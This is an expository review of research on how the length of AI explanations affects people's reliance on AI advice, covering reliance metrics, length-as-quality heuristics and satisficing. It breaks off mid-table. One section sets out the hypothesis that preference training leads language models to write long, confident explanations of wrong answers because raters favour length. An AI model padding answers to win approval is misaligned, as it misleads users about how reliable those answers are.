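# The length of AI advice and how carefully people think about it

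## What it means to rely on AI advice, and how it is measured

When people ask an AI system a question, they usually get an answer and some text giving reasons for it. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether people read the reasons, and whether the answer they finally give is their own or the system's. The length of the text might affect which answer they give, but testing this requires care in choosing what to measure.

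*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) adapts a puzzle from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Where helmets are optional off the road, cyclists who always wear one have fewer collisions than those who wear one only on the road. Yet laws that make helmets compulsory at all times do not reduce the total number of collisions. The task is to choose which of five statements best explains this. Suppose a person has chosen option E, that the places with such laws are more urban, and then asks a chatbot. The chatbot gives a one-line answer, option C (only very careful riders wear a helmet when no law requires it), followed by 150 words of reasons. In the experiment, the reasons were about 80 words long.

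She can check the reasons. If C is true, the riders who always wore helmets had fewer collisions because they were careful, and a law would make careless riders wear helmets without making them ride any better. This supports C as the answer. She can also switch to C without reading past the first line, or keep E, whether or not she has considered C.

A person who checks the AI's answer and one who accepts it unread can give the same final answer, so recording only final answers doesn't distinguish them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) divides people who engage with a task into those who ignore the AI and work out the answer alone, and those who verify the AI's answer, sometimes with the help of its explanation. The final answer doesn't show which of these a person did, either.

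The advice may also be wrong. Another puzzle from the same experiment presents an argument that current theory must be mistaken, because nobody has found the neutron star that a supernova of 1987 should have left behind. Participants had to pick the statement that most strengthens this argument. The best choice is that the instruments have detected neutron stars much farther away, which suggests they would have found this one if it existed. Some participants instead got a fluent paragraph in favour of a weaker option, that this was the first supernova scientists had watched in progress. This paragraph reads much like the one for the right answer, and readers have to think about the argument to notice that the weaker option does little to strengthen it.

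### Reliance, trust and the ways to go wrong

Advice here means the answer an AI system recommends and any explanation shown with it. The human still decides. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), likewise excludes systems that act on their own, even if a human overseer can override them.

Reliance means following the advice, and researchers measure it by whether, or how far, a person's answer moves to the AI's answer. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but follows the adviser's advice because it is the best option available. Trust and reliance are still somewhat related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness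 to rely on the system correlated with how often they followed its recommendations at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

Overreliance means following wrong advice. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice that would have improved the answer. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

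These definitions judge reliance by the outcome, so they can count a reasonable decision as overreliance. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and nothing distinguishes the cases it gets wrong, a person who always follows it will overrely in a tenth of cases on the usual definition, without having decided badly in any of them. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for random errors, which nobody could detect, and reserve case-by-case judgement for systematic errors that a person has some chance of spotting. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and argue that the usual definition produces contradictions. Teams of a human and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the humans follow it too little, yet researchers who analyse the same data find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong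 advice.

The definitions also assume that each question has a known correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a large language model's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask about life choices or ethical judgements. The measurements below come from tasks with known answers, which are only part of what people ask chatbots to help with.

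### Asking for the answer twice

Most experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed to study advice between humans. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI, and 20 of them used some version of this sequence.

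The first answer matters because it shows whether the person already agreed with the AI. If a person picks C, the chatbot recommends C, and the person stays with C, researchers cannot tell whether the advice played any part. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about reliance in general. Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop trials in which the person and the AI agree from the start.

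The choice of measure affects the results a good deal. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people chose the same answer as the AI before seeing its advice and kept it, and 10 of the other 40 switched to the AI's answer. The agreement fraction is 70% and the switch fraction is 25%. The agreement fraction is higher because it includes the 60 people who already agreed with the AI before seeing its advice.

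When answers can only be right or wrong, a disagreement between a person's first answer and the AI's advice can end in four ways. The last column gives an invented example with 80 people, in which 40 start wrong and get right advice, and 40 start right and get wrong advice.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Follows right advice | 28 |
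| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejects wrong advice | 20 |

A drawback of this two-stage design is that people who have just worked on a problem are already thinking about it when they see the advice. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first can be a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. They chose the design partly because crowdworkers with no stake in a question might otherwise accept any answer. Outside the laboratory, many people ask the chatbot first, so two-stage experiments probably understate how often those people accept an answer without reading it.

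Another limit is that the participants were novices, mostly lay users or crowdworkers, in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI.

### The two rates and their ratio

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that many later experiments use. Each has its own denominator:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

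relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

In the table, relative AI reliance is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. Relative self-reliance is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50, so the overreliance rate is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

Bo and colleagues combine the two in what they call the appropriate reliance ratio:

ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

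This ratio divides how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice. In the example it is 0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4. A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, as they would if they never looked at the content. The denominator is 1 minus self-reliance, which is easy to confuse with self-reliance itself because both are 0.50 in the example. If only 10 of 40 people had switched to wrong advice, self-reliance would be 0.75 and the ratio would be 0.70 ÷ 0.25 = 2.8. Dividing by 0.75 instead would give 0.93, which would make an improvement look like a decline.

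The ratio cannot replace the rates, because different rates can give the same ratio. If 14 of 40 people switch to right advice and 10 of 40 to wrong advice, the ratio is again 1.4, although half as many people have gained from the AI. On a question with five options, the person and the AI can also choose different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance, whereas Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person was right at first, so the two groups' self-reliance rates are not directly comparable.

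Schemmer and colleagues' own data show why it helps to read the two rates together. About 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with the reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which means they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the high self-reliance as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but plain reluctance to change one's mind would produce the same pattern. Other participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Their rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, which raises the ratio of switching to right advice over switching to wrong advice from about 1.05 to about 1.27. That looks more like telling good advice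 from bad, though the rise in AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

A single overall score can also mislead because people can score well without thinking. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts everything it recommends will show appropriate reliance in 80% of cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the study found no measurable sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised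 relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed the features behind the AI's answer, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate following advice too often from following it at the wrong moments. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person's final answer matches the AI's, given that the two differed at first. In the table that is (28 + 20) ÷ 80 = 0.60. If each right final answer earns one point, always following the AI would earn 40 points, and so would never following it. A person who could perfectly tell good advice from bad would follow it 40 times and earn 80. The people in the table earned 28 points by switching to right advice and 20 by refusing wrong advice, for a total of 48, which is 32 fewer than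 the maximum.

Of the 32 points they lost, 8 come from following the AI too often and 24 from following it in the wrong cases. They followed it 48 times, 8 more than the ideal. Someone who made 48 switches and placed them as well as possible would take all 40 pieces of right advice and 8 of wrong advice, and would earn 72 points, 8 fewer than the ideal. Guo and colleagues call these two losses reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express them as fractions of the 40 points between the ideal and the better of the two blanket policies, here 0.2 and 0.6. The example assumes that every error is detectable. In their framework, the ideal is what a rational person could achieve with the information on the screen, which will often be less.

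This distinction matters for length because longer advice might change how often people follow the AI without making them better at judging when to follow it. In that case, the added length has not made them think more carefully.

### When the answer is a number

People who estimate a quantity can move part of the way, so a count of switches does not fit. Researchers use the weight of advice instead:

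weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a person estimates 600, sees advice of 800, and revises the estimate to 700, the weight on the advice is (700 − 600) ÷ (800 − 600) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give extreme values when the two are close. One participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment guessed that a jar held 600 chickpeas, saw advice of 544, and revised the guess to 4,480, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers discarded weights above 5 or below −5.

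An average weight of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people adopted it and half ignored it. Any cut-off for what counts as reliance is also somewhat arbitrary. In Bo and colleagues' data, 79.7% of trials counted as reliance if the cut-off was a weight above 0.01, and 32.7% if it was a weight above 0.99.

### Length is not difficulty

Researchers who compare short advice with long advice have usually changed more than the number of words. At least four things can vary.

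Word count is the simplest measure of the length of advice. A writer can double it by saying everything twice, without adding any content, meaning separate reasons, facts or steps. The difficulty of the text depends on its vocabulary, its sentences and what it assumes the reader knows; twenty words of algebra may be harder than a hundred words of plain prose. The time and mental effort needed to check whether the advice is right depend on the question and the reader as much as on the text.

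The full text of the chickpea advice is harder to read than the bare answer, "544" (the jar held 403), but easier to check. A reader given only the number would have to estimate the jar from scratch to check it. The full text assumes a jar 10 cm high and 6 cm across, works out a volume of 282.6 cubic centimetres, and divides by 0.52 for a single chickpea. A reader who follows these steps can see that they leave no room for air between the chickpeas. Extra length that only repeated the answer in a confident tone would not make it easier to check. As Vasconcelos et al. argue, an explanation does not automatically reduce the effort of engaging with a task.

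Few experiments isolate the effect of length. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the estimation advice was longer than the advice on the logic puzzles, but the task was different too, so we can learn little about length by comparing the two. Even when researchers set out to vary length, other features tend to change with it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) compared short, medium and long outputs, and an early look at participants' written comments suggested that the structure of the explanation mattered as well as its length.

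### Signs that someone is thinking

Cognitive engagement is effortful processing of the task or the advice. Researchers do not observe it directly, and time is the easiest substitute to measure. Bo and colleagues divide the time a person spends on the advice stage by the time spent on the first answer. A person who spends 60 seconds answering a puzzle and 30 seconds on the advice would score 0.5.

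The time a participant spends on advice is better evidence that they did not engage with it than that they did. At 200 words a minute, 150 words take 45 seconds to read once, so a participant who moved on after 10 seconds did not read them all. One who stayed for 45 seconds may have read every word without questioning any of it, or may have been doing something else. The problem is worse in studies of length, because longer text takes longer to read even if the reader is no more careful. A person who knows the subject may also spot an error in seconds. Bo and colleagues concluded that spending more time on the advice did not necessarily go with better reliance.

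Other measures have different weaknesses. Researchers can plant an error and see who catches it, which is a more direct test, but the result also depends on what people already know. They can test what participants have learned by asking later questions without advice. They can also ask for written reasons, but people may copy these from the AI's explanation, and the request itself may prompt extra thought. Some interfaces let people open the evidence behind an answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the evidence tended to report relying less on the system, while people who used its explanations tended to report relying more. Reading an AI's explanation and checking its answer against something else seem to be different habits, at least in that sample.

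Many researchers describe the contrast with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, intuitive processes and slow, analytic ones. In intuitive thinking, a person makes a judgement with little effort and before looking for reasons, as when someone sees "C" and feels that the chatbot is probably right. Analytic thinking takes attention and working memory, as when someone tests C against the passage about helmets. Either kind of thinking can lead to good or bad decisions. Quick acceptance is sensible when the system rarely errs and little is at stake, and people can reason slowly and hard to defend an answer they already prefer.

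Four main accounts describe how the length of advice affects whether people check, accept or ignore it. People may treat length as a sign of quality (a length cue) and follow longer advice more readily without judging its content. They may satisfice, stopping at the first answer that seems good enough, and so leave much of a long explanation unread. They may weigh the effort of checking against what a right answer is worth to them, so that longer text leads them to check less if it makes checking harder and more if it makes checking easier. Or they may read the explanation and find it convincing, in which case length matters only through the reasons it adds, good or bad.

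## The view that people take length as a sign of quality

Readers can see how long an answer is even when they cannot tell whether it is right. According to the length-cue account, people assume that an adviser who says more knows more or has taken more care.

If people take length as a sign of quality, longer advice should make them about equally more confident whether it is right or wrong, because readers who judge only by length can't tell the difference. They should also switch to the advice more often in both cases. The effect should be largest among readers who have little reason to think hard or who know too little to check the content.

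### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

This view grew out of research on persuasion. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, described two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people evaluate the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right, and may hardly look at the arguments. The rule saves effort but is less reliable, so people who follow it will accept or reject some conclusions that they would have judged differently after a careful reading. Chaiken therefore expected people to read carefully when their opinion had consequences and to use simple rules otherwise.

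In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) stated the rule for length as "length implies strength". They credited Chaiken (1982) with the idea that people can apply such rules to features of the message as well as to its source.

The main evidence they cited was an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984. Undergraduates read a text in favour of a new exam that students would have to pass to graduate. Some read that it would begin the next year, and others that it would begin in ten years, too late to affect them. The text contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. A Japanese summary, *特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let us keep the quality and the number of arguments apart"), adds that Petty and Cacioppo chose the arguments in a pilot study and matched the strong and weak ones on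 other features, such as how hard they were to understand. The students then rated the proposal on nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish.

When the examination was ten years away, the students' ratings depended on the number of arguments and not on their strength. When it was a year away, and the students had something at stake, their ratings depended on the strength of the arguments and not on the number. Adding strong arguments then made the text more persuasive, and adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

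Careful readers also respond to a longer text, agreeing more if the added reasons are good and less if they are poor. So a rise in agreement as text gets longer does not show that people judged it by its length. It would be stronger evidence if poor reasons raised agreement as much as good ones.

Other experiments give the rule less support. In a 1980 paper, Chaiken herself reported nearly the opposite pattern. She had 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator gave two or six arguments for sleeping less or for changing the academic calendar. Six arguments were more persuasive than two for students who expected to discuss the topic later. The number made no difference to the other students, who agreed more when the administrator had said he enjoyed working with undergraduates. Perhaps students who did not care about the topic could already use the speaker's likability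 as an easy cue and did not need a second one.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) again compared three arguments with nine, and raised the stakes for some students by letting them vote on their own final examination questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect at either level of involvement. The arguments were of middling quality, and the paper suggests that mentioning an examination question may have made all the students more diligent. By contrast, the Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which people imagined being jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from each side. They judged the defendant more guilty when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did. They may have been counting the arguments, but they may also have been weighing them, since seven reasons for guilt may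 well make a better case than one.

All of these experiments have that difficulty to some degree. They vary the number of reasons, and each new reason brings content with it.

### Requests with empty reasons

An empty reason avoids part of the problem, because it adds words and the form of an explanation but no information. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and the rest a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

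| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Both | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given any reason, until the favour is inconvenient enough to make them listen.

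A second experiment suggests that people learn such scripts from experience. Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire with a covering letter that either followed the usual form (a signed request or an unsigned demand) or broke it. Physicians, who the researchers assumed had more experience with such letters, returned 55% of the questionnaires when the form was usual and 32% when it was not. People picked from the telephone directory showed no such preference, returning 20% and 37% respectively. Each percentage comes from 19 or 20 people.

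The evidence for the famous copying-machine result is thin. For small favours, only five more people said yes with an empty reason than with no reason, and a man who knew the hypothesis ran half of the sessions. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, calculated the uncertainty in the figures. Over all requests, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 11 points. For small favours alone, the rise was 33 points with a standard error of 14, which is just over two standard errors. The claim that empty reasons work for small favours but not for big ones rests on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

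Gelman also quotes the abstract of a partial replication by Folkes (1985), who ran four experiments with the same method. She found that people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". People who responded only to the form of a reason would have agreed equally often in both cases. In two of the experiments, with 42 and 96 people, Folkes compared her requests with those of the original study and did not reproduce its results. Langer and her colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That fairly describes their own table, but it is a much weaker claim than the popular one that any reason will do.

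Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to advice from software. "Placebic" is Langer's word for a reason that has the form of an explanation but no content. Thirty people with backgrounds in information technology used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations, which included calories, nutritional values and the system's level of certainty.

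None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad, compared with four of ten who saw placebic explanations and four of ten who saw real ones. People in both groups with explanations also tended to rate the app as more trustworthy. Eiband and colleagues ran no statistical tests because the groups were so small. If the explanations had made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 between two groups of ten would come up by chance about 9% of the time.

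One placebic explanation included a promise that the user would get the best result by taking the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the promise of a better result is information that the group without explanations did not get. All four people who chose the salad in the placebic group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so some of them may have acted on the promise rather than the form of an explanation. The real explanations were longer than the placebic ones (28 words to 11 in one pair, in English translation) but persuaded no more people to choose the salad.

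Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found evidence that people pay attention to the content of an explanation, at least in one image classification task. Participants saw a system classify images and give explanations that did or did not make sense to a human. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations underestimated how accurate the system was.

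### Long and short answers from language models

The most direct evidence that people take length as a sign of quality in AI advice comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants read a language model's answer to a question and estimated the probability that it was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions with short answers. The researchers picked questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

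In the main experiment, the researchers had each model explain its answer in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers gave no instruction about length for the long version and asked the model to use as few words as possible for the short one. The shortest version contained only the answer and the statement of confidence, for example "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

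| Model | Participants | Long (median words) | Short | Confidence statement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each participant judged 40 questions, each in only one version. Across participants, every question appeared about equally often in every version, so a long explanation was no more likely than a short one to come with a right answer.

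People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in short explanations than in bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues measured the evidence for each difference with a Bayes factor, which is how many times as probable the data are if there is a real difference as they are if there is none. The factor was 25 for long against short explanations, enough to make someone who began with even odds about 96% sure of a difference. It was above 100 for short explanations against bare statements. A large factor doesn't mean the difference is large, because a small difference can also produce one if the measurement is precise enough.

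The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose someone gives ratings of 90% and 70% to two right answers, and 80% and 60% to two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Someone who guesses would score 0.5, and someone who always rates right answers higher would score 1.

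The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement of confidence. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which means the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference to people's ability to discriminate. By the usual conventions, that is moderate evidence of no difference. The models' own confidence, which participants never saw, discriminated much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78.

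Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a simple cue. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not change how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as we would expect if people had responded only to the amount of text.

But people who read every word could produce the same result. Most participants did not know enough to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were not reliably better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who can't check an answer might read a long explanation attentively,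 find its reasons plausible and become more confident, whether or not the answer is right.

The participants did pay attention to some of the content. The statement of confidence had a strong effect, with Bayes factors above 100 for each step from "not sure" to "sure". These statements were unrelated to whether the answer was right, because each question appeared with all three levels of confidence. Following them would have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may partly explain why the AUCs at every length were so close to 0.5.

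The long explanations also differed from the short ones in content. One question asks what two carts have in common after a moving cart hits the other and sticks to it. The answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's short, confident explanation claimed that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is wrong. The long version added that the carts have different masses, so their momenta and kinetic energies must differ, which is a good reason to rule out two of the other options. A reader who became more confident after reading it would not have been judging by length. In other cases the added text gave grounds for doubt, such as a remark that confirming the answer might need further research.

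A cleaner test would add words without adding reasons. Steyvers and colleagues cite one from another field. Goldberg and colleagues (2023) found that people judged longer peer reviews (experts' reports on submitted papers) to be more persuasive and informative even though the information was the same. This supports the length cue more directly than any of the experiments with AI advice, but the readers were judging the review itself and did not have to decide whether to adopt an answer. In the AI research, Vasconcelos et al. found that hard-to-read written explanations did not raise overreliance above a bare answer. A simple preference for more text would not predict that result.

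The experiment also measured confidence, not reliance. Participants did not answer before seeing the model's answer, so the results cannot show how often a longer explanation changes someone's mind.

The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the questions were selected to be hard for them. If a newer model answered far more of the same questions correctly, people's confidence in its answers would be misplaced less often. But people may still respond to length in the same way, and they would be no better at noticing the newer model's errors on questions that are hard for it.

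### How a preference for length can enter training

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to write explanations that people find too convincing. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer longer answers, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

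In a common form of this method, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer about 0.4 higher. In training, the language model can gain those 0.4 points by writing more, without being right more often. Adding a correct and relevant fact might raise the score as much, but that requires knowledge the model may lack. Because training repeats this comparison over a very large number of answers, a modest preference among raters can steadily push the model towards longer text.

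Some developers use a language model instead of people to rate answers, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Steyvers and colleagues cite Saito and colleagues (2023), who studied a bias towards wordy answers in language models that label preferences. Steyvers and colleagues also cite Bower and colleagues (2024) for the claim that people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations.

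Steyvers and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their experiment shows that people are more confident in longer explanations, and that all three models wrote the long version when given no instructions about length, but it does not show that training on preferences made the explanations long. Testing that would require comparing the same model before and after such training, on the same questions. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest a possible reason for overconfident explanations. Once a model has selected an answer, it may produce whatever text makes that answer look most likely, much as people talk up an option after choosing it. This could explain why explanations of wrong answers are so assertive, but not why they are long.

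Developers can try to correct for the bias by estimating how much of the raters' preference is associated with length alone and subtracting that part from the reward. But some answers are longer because they contain more of what the person needs. Penalizing every extra word would also penalize useful detail, and might teach the model to leave out a caveat or a step that the reader needs in order to check the answer.

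### When length is good evidence

The best objection to the account's suggestion that people who go by length are making a mistake is that length can be real evidence of knowledge or care. Someone who understands a subject can usually say more about it than someone who is guessing, and Wood and colleagues note that people may learn to go by length because strong messages do tend to be longer. A reader who cannot judge the content might therefore do better to use length than to ignore it.

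An invented example shows how useful length could be as a sign of quality. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers and 60 are right. Of the right answers, 42 are long, but only 16 of the 40 wrong ones are, perhaps because there is less to say for a wrong answer. Then 42 of the 58 long answers (72%) are right, compared with 18 of the 42 short ones (43%). A reader who knows nothing about the subject should be a good deal more confident in a long answer than in a short one.

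Now suppose the adviser learns to make 28 of its 40 wrong answers long as well. Then 42 of the 70 long answers and 18 of the 30 short ones are right, which is 60% in both cases. The adviser is as accurate as before, but length no longer indicates whether an answer is right. A reader who still uses the old rule will think a long answer has a 72% chance of being right, which is 12 percentage points too high.

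Length is a useful sign of quality only if right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues they did not, because the researchers set the length by instruction and gave the same answers at all three lengths. Participants who relied on length may still have been acting sensibly, if they had learned from human writing that longer answers tend to be better and had no reason to think the experiment would be different.

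Outside the laboratory, the connection between length and quality is probably weaker for language models than for people. A person who writes three paragraphs has usually spent time on them, and few people will do that for an answer they have made up. A language model can write 115 words in support of a wrong answer about as easily as in support of a right one. If its training has rewarded length for its own sake, the connection is weaker still. It might even reverse if a model both writes more about difficult questions and makes more errors on them, because its long answers would then be wrong more often than its short ones.

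The defence also fails when the reader has better evidence than length, as in the neutron-star puzzle, where readers could identify the weaker option by thinking about the argument. For readers who cannot check the content, a statement of confidence can be more useful than length if it reflects how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For all three models, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they were with the default explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because people who doubted the model's answer did not know enough to find a better one.

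## The view that people stop at a good-enough answer

People can also satisfice, which means they stop once they have an answer that seems good enough, before the length of an explanation makes any difference to them. On this account, someone who copies the chatbot's answer and someone who ignores it may be following the same rule, and differ only in which answer first seemed good enough.

### Simon's house seller

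Herbert Simon proposed the idea as an alternative to "economic man", who knows his options, can rank every possible result, and works out which option is best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people make these calculations, or could make them, in choices of any complexity. He set out to describe a person with limited knowledge and computing power.

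One of Simon's examples is a man selling a house. The man decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price, and this is his aspiration level. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer of at least $15,000 and never finds out whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000. In 1956 Simon called this way of choosing "satisficing", as opposed to optimizing.

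Satisficing can save a lot of work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly good move in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The aspiration level changes with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who gets only low offers will lower his price. He can also look for options he had not considered, such as advertising in another town. Simon thought that more persistent people would rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their standard. A persistent chatbot user who found an answer unconvincing would consult another source, while a less persistent one would settle for it.

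Simon also showed that a perfectly informed seller should hold out each day for the amount he can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and carrying on. Suppose he has three days, must sell by the third, and each day gets one offer of $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, all equally likely. If he reaches the third day, he can expect $15,000. He should therefore refuse $10,000 on the second day, so if he reaches that day he can expect about $16,700. On the first day he should refuse $15,000 as well. But this calculation requires the seller to know the chances of every future offer. Simon's seller doesn't know them, so he starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

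Simon's paper is theoretical. He drew his assumptions from everyday experience and left it to others to find out how often people choose this way.

### From choosing to reading

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick explained careless survey answers as satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, search her memory, form a judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing she takes all these steps less thoroughly, and may pick the first option that seems acceptable. In strong satisficing she skips the memory search and the judgement, and gives an answer that only looks reasonable or picks one at random. Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are hard and when people have less ability or motivation.

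People who take AI advice are satisficing weakly if they skim the explanation and accept the first reason that sounds right, and strongly if they adopt the answer without looking at the explanation. Their reading times would differ, but both groups could miss the weakness in the wrong advice about the neutron star.

Chaiken, whose work on persuasion also underlies the length-cue account, added a rule for when people stop reading, called the sufficiency principle. In the version she published with Liberman and Eagly in 1989, people compare how confident they are in a judgement with how confident they want to be. Simple rules may be enough to make them that confident. If not, they process the message more carefully until they are. The principle suggests that people will read more if they want to be more confident, perhaps because the stakes are higher, or if a reason for doubt makes them less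 confident.

Bo and colleagues suggest that chatbot users who satisfice, looking only far enough to make a good-enough decision, will get little from explanations or complicated warnings. One such warning highlights the words a model was unsure of. To understand it, users have to know that the highlights show uncertainty about individual words rather than about the meaning of the answer.

### One stopping rule, three kinds of behaviour

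The same rule can lead people to ignore, adopt or read advice. Suppose three people each want to be 80% sure of an answer (an aspiration level of 0.8). Each considers her own answer first, then the AI's, and reads the explanation only if neither is good enough.

| Person | Confidence in her own answer | Trust in the AI | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
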